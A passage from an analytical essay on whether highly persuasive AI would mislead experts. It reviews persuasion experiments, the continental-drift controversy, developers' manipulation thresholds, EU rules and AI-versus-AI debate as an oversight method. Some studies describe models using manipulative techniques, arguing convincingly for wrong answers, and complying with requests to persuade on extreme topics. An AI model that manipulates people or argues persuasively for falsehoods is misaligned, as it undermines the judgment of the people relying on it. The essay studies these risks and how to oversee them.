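She may still have good reason not to read it. With a ratio of 1.1, a convincing argument would raise the probability of a claim from 20% to only about 22%, which may not be worth an afternoon. Mathematicians who are reluctant to read AI-written papers may be making this kind of judgment about their time. If they don't read a paper, they lose the chance to learn something from it, but they can still consistently believe that a convincing proof is evidence.

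An expert who doesn't know the ratio can lose about as much accuracy by ignoring arguments as by being moved by them. In the immunologist's example, ignoring arguments when the ratio is really about 2 worsens her Brier score (a measure of error) by about 0.018. Her score worsens by almost the same amount if every argument comes from the AI, so that the ratio is really 1, and she responds as though it were 2. Ignoring arguments is the safer policy only if she thinks the ratio is more likely to be 1 than 2, or if false beliefs would do more harm than missed truths. False beliefs often do more harm when a doctor is choosing a risky treatment, but seldom when a researcher is deciding what to test next.

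Persuasive AI would therefore give experts good reason to discount some arguments, and often to discount arguments in general slightly. It would justify ignoring all arguments only under conditions much more extreme than any experiment has found.

### Whether people discount messages they know are AI-written

People may discount too little, or discount the wrong things. Most of the relevant experiments studied members of the public.

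*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label made no substantial difference.

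People also respond to AI in conversation much as they would to a person. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no evidence that an AI became less persuasive when researchers called it an expert, which implied it was human, or made it sound more human. The researchers think the AI's facts persuaded people, so it mattered little who people thought was supplying them.

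Other studies do find an effect. In informal debates between people and language models, Wynter and Yuan (2026) found that people were more critical of the arguments when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. The models could still sway both their opponents and the audience. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes two more studies. Ji and Zhang found that the label "AI-written" made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. In a study by Ballot and colleagues, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and their belief in the theories fell more if they thought they were talking with a human.

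Differences in the messages may explain some of the disagreement. The American experiment used messages that were deliberately factual and logical and drew on credible sources. The researchers suggest that labels might matter more if AI made more personal appeals. They also note that their participants came from an online panel in 2024, and public opinion of AI may have changed since.

### Discounting too little, or the wrong things

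The label experiments show that people often don't discount an argument when told that AI wrote it, but this isn't necessarily a mistake. If a message is accurate and its conclusion is sound, readers should believe it whoever wrote it. The psychologist Tom Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that AI's persuasiveness is good news, because AI persuades by giving people information in conversation and can do so on a scale that human conversation can't match.

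The quiz in which a human or Claude argued for a randomly chosen answer is a better test, because people could learn nothing from which answer the persuader defended. Averaged over the questions where Claude argued for the right answer and those where it argued for the wrong one, people were right about 68.8% of the time. People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time, so those who heard Claude's arguments would have done slightly better by ignoring them. With human persuaders, the gains and losses cancelled out exactly. The difference with Claude is small and might be due to chance, but it fits the view that laypeople discount a fluent AI too little.

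Sometimes people discount an AI for poor reasons. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who held a misconception about economics talked briefly with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the view that academic economists share, without making anything up. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had been led to see it as politically biased. If the economists were right, this suspicion kept people from correcting their mistakes. The AI label on health corrections and the belief that one was talking with a machine about COVID-19 did the same kind of harm, since the AI was arguing against falsehoods in both cases.

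People seem to be better at noticing bad reasons than at keeping track of how reliable an AI has been. Landes (2026) studied how people respond to an AI's advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Participants decided whether to defer to the AI one answer at a time, and its past performance didn't explain when they did. Good reasons made its advice no more persuasive than no reasons, but bad reasons may have made it less persuasive. Judging each answer by its reasons protects people from clumsy arguments, but it helps little against an AI whose bad arguments look good, because the AI's record is then the best evidence that something is wrong.

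Experts have been both too trusting and too dismissive. The physicians in the dermatology study accepted most of the wrong answers that seemed to have support, while the physicians who gained little from GPT-4 probably ignored some good advice. Neither study was designed to measure whether experts were becoming more trusting or more dismissive over time.

For now, then, misplaced confidence seems more likely than a general refusal to update, at least when AI's arguments are factual and look well supported. That could change quickly, because people's suspicion doesn't depend only on how often an AI is wrong. In the economics experiment, appearing politically biased made ChatGPT less persuasive, even though it was arguing for the experts' view.

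## Whether knowledge would grow more slowly

Premise 5 is that intellectual progress would slow if experts stopped trusting their sense of being convinced. Birnbaum argues that many advances began when experts took a strange idea seriously. But experts also accept ideas because an experiment works, a prediction comes true or a product does what its makers claim, and persuasive AI can't easily change those results.

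Biologists, for example, could compare the predictions of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with shapes they had measured. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička 2026), a survey of AI in science, describes how researchers combined AlphaFold with laboratory work to find the structure of a malaria protein after the leading experimental methods had failed. It also reports that papers written by an AI system passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. Passing review shows only that the reviewers thought the papers good enough, which is much weaker evidence for the papers' conclusions than agreement with measurements would be.

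Even in experimental fields, arguments help researchers decide what to test. Suppose a field produces 1,000 new ideas a year, of which 10 are true, and can test only 40 of them. If researchers choose at random, they will confirm about 4 true ideas in a decade. Now suppose they test only ideas whose arguments convince them, and they judge arguments as well as the immunologist did before AI arrived, when 80% of arguments for true claims and 20% of arguments for false ones were convincing. They will then confirm about 16. If AI writes 30% of the arguments, and those arguments convince researchers 95% of the time whether or not the claims are true, they will confirm about 8. If researchers respond by ignoring arguments, they will again confirm about 4.

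In this example, persuasive AI halves the rate of discovery, and the rate halves again if the researchers stop using arguments. But if AI also made tests cheap enough to run 80 a year, the researchers could keep using arguments and confirm about 16 true ideas a decade, the same as before persuasive AI.

### Continental drift

Geologists debated continental drift for about forty years before they had decisive data. In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. This would explain why distant continents had similar fossils. An older explanation was that land between them had collapsed into ocean floor as the Earth cooled and shrank. But gravity measurements had shown that mountains float on denser material below, so a continent couldn't simply sink.

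According to the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, geologists rejected drift even though several scientists had proposed causes for it. She says the usual explanation for the rejection, that nobody could say what moved the continents, is false. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. John Joly thought that heat from radioactivity periodically melted the layer beneath them. Arthur Holmes proposed that this heat drove slow currents in the Earth's mantle, which carried the continents along. Geologists now generally accept his explanation. Many of his contemporaries also thought he had found the cause, but the opposition to drift didn't weaken.

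Opposition to continental drift was fiercest in the United States, which Oreskes traces to American geologists' earlier commitments. They believed in weighing several hypotheses at once, and they thought Wegener had started with a theory and then looked for evidence. Drift also seemed to contradict a model of the Earth's crust that had worked very well for American surveyors. And it made the present a less reliable guide to the past, which many geologists thought would make their subject unscientific. The National Center for Science Education's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists studied the Southern Hemisphere, so they weren't working on the questions that drift answered.

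In 1933, two American geologists proposed another explanation for the fossils, that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. Their only evidence for the bridges was the fossils themselves, but the idea won wide acceptance. Alexander du Toit's 1937 book, which brought together the geological evidence for drift, had little effect in North America.

British geophysicists reopened the question in the 1950s, when they found that rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. At first they mostly thought the poles had moved, but measurements from India and Australia suggested that the continents had. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea and proposed that currents in the mantle push the sea floor apart at mid-ocean ridges. Lawrence Morley, and independently Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, worked out how to test this. The Earth's magnetic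 field reverses from time to time, so if new sea floor keeps forming at the ridges, it should carry parallel stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions. Researchers had confirmed this pattern by 1966.

### If geologists had discounted being convinced

Most American geologists weren't convinced by the arguments for continental drift, so a habit of discounting such arguments would have made little difference to them. It would have mattered more for the few who were convinced.

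Much of the decisive data would have existed anyway, because the British groups were studying the Earth's magnetic field and the US Navy had paid for surveys of the sea floor for military reasons. But somebody had to work out that a spreading sea floor would produce magnetic stripes. To do that, they had to think the idea likely enough to be worth checking, even if they didn't yet believe it. If Hess, Morley, Vine and Matthews had not taken a good argument as a reason to look further, scientists might have had the magnetic data for years without understanding it.

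Discounting would also have had a benefit. Experts accepted the false idea of land bridges because of an argument. If American geologists had been warier of that argument, they might have kept the question open and paid more attention to du Toit.

This case therefore supports premise 5 only modestly. People also remember it because the rejected idea was right, but the same stubbornness protected geologists from many wrong ideas. Discoveries about rock magnetism and the sea floor eventually convinced most scientists, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* notes that some prominent American academics still held out until late in the 1970s. Arguments mattered here mainly for deciding what to look for and how to interpret it, while data changed most people's minds. Persuasive AI would therefore do most of its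 damage after an idea is proposed and before its first good test, a period that lasted half a century for continental drift.

### If AI knows more than the experts

Michael Dickens disagreed with Birnbaum, arguing that an AI this persuasive would have more expertise than any human, so human experts' judgment would no longer matter. He acknowledged that he would be wrong if AI became superpersuasive while still worse than people at most things, but he thought this unlikely.

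Current AI systems provide some evidence against his assumption that persuasive skill and knowledge rise together. In the 2026 contests, AI beat champion debaters mainly because it could supply more information in the time allowed. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of checkable claims in each conversation, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was only about a point and could have been due to chance. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

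Knowledge does help a persuader, though. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students and online workers discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an advisor, either a person or GPT-5, who argued for an assigned answer. Even when the assigned answer was right, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The researchers suggest that people often didn't know enough to explain a correct answer convincingly. But GPT-5's knowledge didn't stop it from arguing for a wrong answer when assigned one, and it made false statements in 96% of those conversations.

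If Dickens is right and AI overtakes human experts in every field, people will still have to decide which AI to believe, since different companies' models may disagree or serve different interests. They could judge each model by its record, but Jones and colleagues found that this works only under certain conditions. In their third experiment, each participant had four conversations with an AI that was always right or always wrong. In the fifth, the AI argued against an answer the participant had got right and felt confident about.

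| Did participants learn the correct answers along the way? | Gave in to an AI that had been right four times | Gave in to an AI that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Participants learned to distrust the bad AI only if the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the difference between the two AIs could easily have been due to chance. The good record also misled people, as two thirds of those who had seen the AI proved right four times let it talk them out of a correct answer. These participants were laypeople, and experts might respond differently. Across the first three experiments, people who said they tended to think hard about things were somewhat more difficult to persuade.

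This is a problem for the hope that AI could earn people's trust on questions they can check and then guide them on questions they can't. There is no agreed way to test whether an AI with a good record in chemistry is also reliable in ethics, and philosophers' approval is a poor substitute because they might approve of convincing mistakes. Knowing more also doesn't settle what to do. Even if an AI could predict exactly how many lives a compulsory vaccine would save, people would still have to weigh those lives against the freedom to refuse it. McKenna expects people who doubt a vaccine to distrust any AI that officials use to promote it, so people would argue about the AI too.

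A discovery can also go unused if people won't believe it. Holmes had roughly the right mechanism for continental drift decades before most geologists accepted that continents move. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a similar problem could arise on a larger scale, because people might become more stubborn and sceptical of arguments once AI can argue for any view better than humans can.

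Dickens's objection is therefore strongest where AI can do the research, run the tests and apply the results by itself, because knowledge could then grow quickly even if human experts had stopped listening to arguments. The objection is weaker where people have to approve a treatment, pay for a project or vote for a policy, because their willingness to believe a true claim still affects what happens.

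### Better advocates and better information

AI could also speed up progress by helping true ideas get serious consideration. The American geologist Frank Taylor published a theory similar to Wegener's in 1910, and most of his colleagues ignored it. Wegener's case was more cogent and comprehensive, and NASA Earth Observatory says it was impossible to ignore. An AI could help someone like Taylor make a case as good as Wegener's.

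But Wegener's better case mostly drew angry attacks, so good advocacy may do more to get an idea noticed than accepted. AI can help false ideas in the same way, so its effect on knowledge depends on whether it helps true ones more. The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that this varies with how sure people already are.

When participants were only 50% confident in their answers, the researchers estimate that AI changed the minds of 83% of those who had been wrong and 82% of those who had been right, so truth had almost no advantage. At 90% confidence, the figures were 77% and 60%. This is mildly encouraging for ideas like continental drift, whose opponents were confident and wrong, although geologists were far more committed to their views than people answering a quiz. It is less encouraging for new questions on which experts have no firm opinion.

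Experts might gain more from AI as a source of information than as an advocate. Jedlička describes Robin, a system that analysed hundreds of papers in about half an hour. Its developers estimated that the same work would take people 294 hours. Robin proposed two drugs for a common cause of blindness, and both gave encouraging results in laboratory tests. Google's Co-Scientist suggested how bacteria pass certain genes to each other, and a separate human-led project confirmed the mechanism. In both cases, researchers could judge the idea by the results instead of by how well the AI had argued for it.

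Laypeople also seem to value the information. *Just the Facts* (2026) surveyed people who believed a conspiracy theory less after talking with an AI. When asked what had persuaded them, most mentioned facts, evidence or logic that addressed their particular doubts, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. But people whom an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory might well give the same answer.

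### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna thinks the main danger lies elsewhere. In *Sophistry on steroids*, he describes a "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use when discussing moral, political and social questions. Nobody can think of every argument alone, so people rely on each other, and on institutions such as universities and the media, for a fair sample of the arguments on each side.

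He argues that AI could distort this sample because it produces far more arguments than people can, and only a few companies can afford to build the leading models. Those companies could then decide which arguments most people hear. Even if they meant well, their mistakes and preferences would affect the balance of arguments on every issue. This could happen without superpersuasive AI. McKenna doubted that AI would ever be much more persuasive than people. The 2026 contests make that view harder to hold, but his argument doesn't depend on that view.

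The harm he describes could occur even if experts could still tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose there are ten theories about the cause of a disease, and the leading models produce arguments for only nine of them. A specialist could correctly reject all nine and never come across the tenth, which is true. Better judgment wouldn't help her, but a wider range of sources might. Her colleagues couldn't correct her either if they used the same models.

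The reverse can happen too. If thousands of competing suppliers sent her equally convincing arguments for all ten theories, the marketplace would be balanced, but she would not know which theory to believe.

Giving everyone access to the best models wouldn't fully solve McKenna's problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that make them could still bias a debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. Open models, which people can run on their own machines, also make it harder for a few companies to control the supply, although developers still choose how to train them.

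McKenna's argument is most convincing for public debates. Specialists still write many of the arguments in their own fields, which gives them some protection, but they will lose that protection if they all come to rely on the same few models for ideas. The harm he describes could arrive well before the one Birnbaum fears, because it doesn't require AI that can convince experts regardless of the truth.

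### Which fields are most exposed

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned to distrust a bad advisor only when they found out the right answers. A field's exposure should therefore depend largely on how soon its experts can check a claim without relying on anyone's argument. The table lists fields from least to most exposed.

| Kind of field | What can settle a dispute | Likely wait |
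|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics and algorithms | A program that checks the proof or runs the algorithm | Minutes to days |
| Laboratory chemistry and cell biology | A repeated experiment | Days to months |
| Clinical medicine | Trials and patients' long-term health | Years |
| Historical sciences, such as geology | New kinds of evidence | Sometimes decades |
| Economic policy and long-range forecasting | Outcomes with many possible causes | Years, often without a clear answer |
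| Ethics and much of philosophy | Nothing that everyone accepts | No end in sight |

Researchers hardly need to find the AI convincing in the cases at the top of the table. Jedlička describes FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores each proposed solution and filters out errors. In chemistry, a robotic system called ChemAgents searched for a better catalyst by running its own experiments and analysing data from 100 of them.

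Medicine is more exposed because early tests answer only part of the question. Developers may learn within weeks that a drug works on cells in a dish, but they need years of trials to find out whether it helps patients. Until then, they have to rely partly on arguments to decide whether to continue. Geologists may have to wait even longer, since they can't rerun the history of the Earth. Disputes over economic policy may continue even after the outcome is known, because each side can credit a recovery to a different cause. Moral philosophers can test arguments against each other and against their intuitions, but a persuasive AI could influence their view of both.

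Some of the most exposed fields may have less to lose, because an expert's agreement there may already be weak evidence that a claim is true. Clinical medicine could lose more, because many specialists judge arguments well today but might act on a false one for years before a trial refuted it. Exposure also varies within a field. A chemist can check a reaction in an afternoon, but when choosing which line of research to fund for the next ten years, she depends on arguments nearly as much as a philosopher does.

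## Developers' limits and legal rules on persuasive AI

Developers and governments can decide which persuasive models people get to use and what those models may do. Their current rules mainly cover manipulation that could do serious harm. Most of these rules don't apply when an AI misleads an expert by mistake.

Several leading developers publish safety frameworks, in which they name capabilities that could be dangerous and commit to precautions if a model turns out to have them. Google DeepMind's framework includes manipulation. OpenAI's used to include persuasion, and Anthropic decided in 2024 that it was too early to include persuasion in its own.

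### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. In the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its conversations with people. There must also be a reasonable expectation of severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

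When a model reaches an earlier alert threshold, Google DeepMind staff assess how close it is to the main threshold and plan a response. If it reaches the main threshold, the company will release it only after adding safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse, and after an internal body has accepted an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. These conditions apply only to releases outside the company, so employees could use the model without them.

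The company has also set lower thresholds for some other dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, to cover harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such threshold for manipulation, so a model that misled many scientists without causing a disaster might trigger no precautions under the framework.

When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk, it can also consider what its rivals offer. If another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, one more release probably adds little risk. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but every developer could use it. In the immunologist's example, the harm depended on how much of her reading AI wrote, and many models together could write most of it even if each added only a little.

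In April 2026, the company raised the level of security it recommends against theft of such a model. It argues against costlier measures on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself, but it doesn't specify how. The most obvious defence for experts is to distrust AI-written arguments, but then they would reject correct ones too.

Outsiders have little say in these decisions. A review of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with limited external accountability.

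### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind used this threshold when it decided to release Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific. Some talked with a model that was told to persuade them of a particular position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. The researchers measured everyone's opinion before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

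Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. The difference between the two models wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, but the researchers saw no evidence that this made it more effective. They concluded that the model hadn't come near the alert threshold, and the company judged it acceptable to release.

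The report gives no figure for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it. Flashcards are a weak standard of comparison, since they can't answer objections. The lack of a clear improvement on the previous model is reassuring only if that model was safe. Like the contests with debaters, the test measured how much laypeople's views changed, not whether they moved closer to the truth, so it has little bearing on premise 3.

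The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues, also of laypeople, suggests that a rule against manipulative techniques could lead developers to remove most manipulative cues from a model's messages but leave much of its persuasive power intact. In the experiments on public policy, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when the researchers told it to use such cues. When they told it only to persuade people and not to deceive them, 8.8% did. The two versions didn't differ significantly there in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. In finance and health, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures.

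The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in one field poorly predicted results in the others. So a regulator who wanted to know whether a model could mislead toxicologists would have to test it on toxicologists. Google DeepMind has continued to test for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, includes an assessment against the threshold and independent outside testing.

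Other researchers test whether a model is willing to persuade, rather than whether it succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A release test based on effectiveness alone could miss this difference. But refusing extreme requests does little to protect experts, because a false claim about liver damage doesn't look extreme. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also argued very effectively for conspiracy theories.

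### OpenAI and Anthropic

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI graded each danger from low to critical. A model would reach the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own natural interest. OpenAI said it would release only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards.

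OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version (OpenAI, 2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that some people praised the new version for its clearer categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion.

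These rules have an advantage over a threshold because they can apply to weak models as well as strong ones. But a tracked category commits a company to act on what its tests find. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the critical level for cybersecurity as one reason for strengthening its safeguards. An equally striking result on persuasion would not cross any threshold under the April 2025 framework.

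In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitments about them, saying that the capability was not yet understood well enough. Google DeepMind calls research on severe harm from manipulation "nascent", but it set a provisional threshold. Such a threshold at least obliges the company to keep measuring, though it can make an immature test look more reassuring than it is.

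### European rules

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI outright, and the ban has applied since February 2025. Under Article 5, a use is illegal if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The AI uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
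3. They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it too applies only to significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues used a lower threshold for harm in their experiments, partly because small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society. Harm from misled experts could add up in the same way, since thousands of chemists who accept a false claim could set back their field even if each does little damage.

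The EU also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for these developers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce them in August 2026.

Developers who sign the code's safety chapter have to assess their most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the same four in an example safety framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to assess manipulation even if their own frameworks don't include a threshold for it.

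The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The second group could include a drug regulator or the scientists who advise her. But "strategic" suggests that the distortion must be deliberate.

Governments had limited evidence of real harm when they wrote these rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that many governments support, concluded that in experiments, AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content. It also concluded that people have used AI for manipulation outside the laboratory, though not yet widely, and that such use may increase as models improve. The report came out in February 2026, before AI beat champion debaters in contests, so its first conclusion now understates how persuasive AI can be in conversation.

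### An honest adviser that gets it wrong

Suppose a toxicologist has to decide whether a new compound is safe enough to test on volunteers. She asks an AI adviser, which says the compound doesn't damage the liver. It cites eight real studies, describes them accurately and answers all her objections. But it has overlooked a ninth study, and its conclusion is wrong. Nobody told it to mislead her, and its answer matches its best estimate. She is convinced and approves the trial.

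| Rule | What it targets | Does it cover the adviser? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Models that people could misuse to cause severe harm | No, because nobody is misusing it |
| OpenAI's restrictions on use | Political campaigning, lobbying and other misuse | No |
| The AI Act's ban | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | Probably not, even if volunteers are hurt |
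| The EU code of practice | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour | Probably not, though a risk assessment might reveal the problem |

If the compound injured several volunteers, the harm would be significant, but the adviser still wouldn't have used a manipulative or deceptive technique. If the manufacturer had instructed the adviser to hide the ninth study, that would be deception, and the AI Act's ban could well apply, even though the toxicologist would have read the same eight studies and made the same mistake.

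Unlike a ban, Google DeepMind's threshold concerns what a model could do rather than what happened in one conversation. The adviser might be powerful enough to cross it, in which case the company would add safeguards before releasing it. But monitoring accounts and blocking malicious requests wouldn't catch an unintentional error in the adviser's answer to an honest question.

The gap starts with the definitions. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of undermining someone's reasoning from the harm that results if that person then makes a bad decision. In their account, manipulation always causes the first harm and sometimes the second, whereas the adviser causes only the second. They say they aren't addressing when rational persuasion might cause harm, so they don't cover the adviser's case.

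A rule that covered the toxicologist would have to depend on how often the adviser is right and how often specialists follow it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure both, as they did in the dermatology study. Such a rule would be closer to the standards for a diagnostic test than to a law against fraud.

### The case against stricter limits

People often benefit from being persuaded. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts an AI that gives someone the facts they need to make a good decision about their health with one that frightens them into a bad one. A limit on persuasiveness would make both AIs less effective.

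In the dermatology study, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's advice, but its wrong advice led them to abandon 17 right ones. If a rule had made the AI half as convincing in both cases, they would have made 55 fewer corrections and avoided eight or nine mistakes. That would be worthwhile only if each mistake the AI caused did more than six times as much harm as a missed correction. Persuasiveness would do less good in a less accurate AI, which is a reason to regulate accuracy first.

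Regulators would also struggle to distinguish persuading from informing, since the AI that beat the debaters did so mainly by supplying information. A rule that allowed AI to inform but not to persuade would therefore still permit its most effective method of persuasion.

Static information can persuade people too. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people who read one-sided cards were more likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who talked with an AI that hadn't been told to manipulate them. A regulator that banned the conversation but allowed the cards would be banning the less persuasive of the two.

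Developers can also restrict which conclusions an AI may defend. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google bans its model from giving medical advice or information that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus. This should prevent many harmful mistakes, especially among patients who can't check the advice. But in research, such a rule would block the strange new ideas that Birnbaum wants experts to take seriously. In American geology in the 1930s, it would have let an AI argue for land bridges but not for continental drift. The rule also wouldn't have stopped the adviser from misleading the toxicologist if her compound were too new for any consensus to exist.

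## Methods that help experts tell sound arguments from convincing ones

A method protects an expert's judgment if it widens the gap between how often true claims convince her and how often false ones do. In the dermatology study, physicians who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 1.8 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. A warning that made them half as willing to switch would leave that ratio unchanged and prevent half of their switches to right answers. A method that halved only the switches to wrong answers would double the ratio to 3.6. Both would reduce over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, and many studies report only that reduction.

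### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a judge. In a typical version, the judge sees a question with two possible answers. The AIs defend one answer each over several rounds, replying to each other, and then the judge chooses. Developers can also use debates for training, by rewarding the AI that wins.

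The proposal assumes that lying is harder than exposing a lie. An AI that defends a false claim about a drug has to keep its whole story consistent, while its opponent needs only one study that contradicts that story. The opponent can also bring up a study the first AI left out.

Most experiments compare debate with a single adviser who argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story that the debaters could quote from but the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two humans and 74% after hearing from a single human. When AI did the arguing, debate had no advantage (78% with debate, 80% with a single adviser). The researchers think this was partly because their AI was bad at arguing for wrong answers, so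 a single AI adviser misled judges less than a human one did.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about a text they could not see. More persuasive advisers made AI judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Human judges also did better with debate than with a single adviser, though they were no more accurate when they could question the debaters than when they just read the transcript. The human judges' confidence was also informative. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

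In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Participants gave an answer, questioned either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and then answered again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

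| Who argued | Wrong first answers that people corrected | Right first answers that people abandoned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 45.7% | 30.9% | 1.5 |
| Two debaters | 44.8% | 15.2% | 3.0 |

People corrected their mistakes about equally often with debate and with a single adviser, but with debate they gave up right answers only half as often. Debate therefore made them better at telling true claims from false ones, not just harder to convince. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. The single-adviser score was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% to everything. The benefit of debate was clearest for people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, its lead over the single adviser was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

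A newer experiment gives weaker support for debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each participant judged only one exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may have been a return towards that level. With only about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the final difference of 9 points could also be luck.

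Combining several judges worked better. When the researchers grouped people's answers after the debate and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

The researchers also tested panels of AI judges told to start from true or false beliefs. In seven-judge panels built from a single model, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models and gave them different personalities, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. An expert who wants AI to review a debate should probably use models from different developers.

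### When debate doesn't help

The single adviser in these experiments was wrong half the time, but real AI advisers are usually more accurate. If people responded to a more accurate adviser exactly as they did in the COVID-19 study, an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would match debate. Debate is therefore most useful when the AI is unreliable or nobody knows how reliable it is.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of debate with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and told them the AI was usually right. Everyone recorded an answer and then talked with the AI. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

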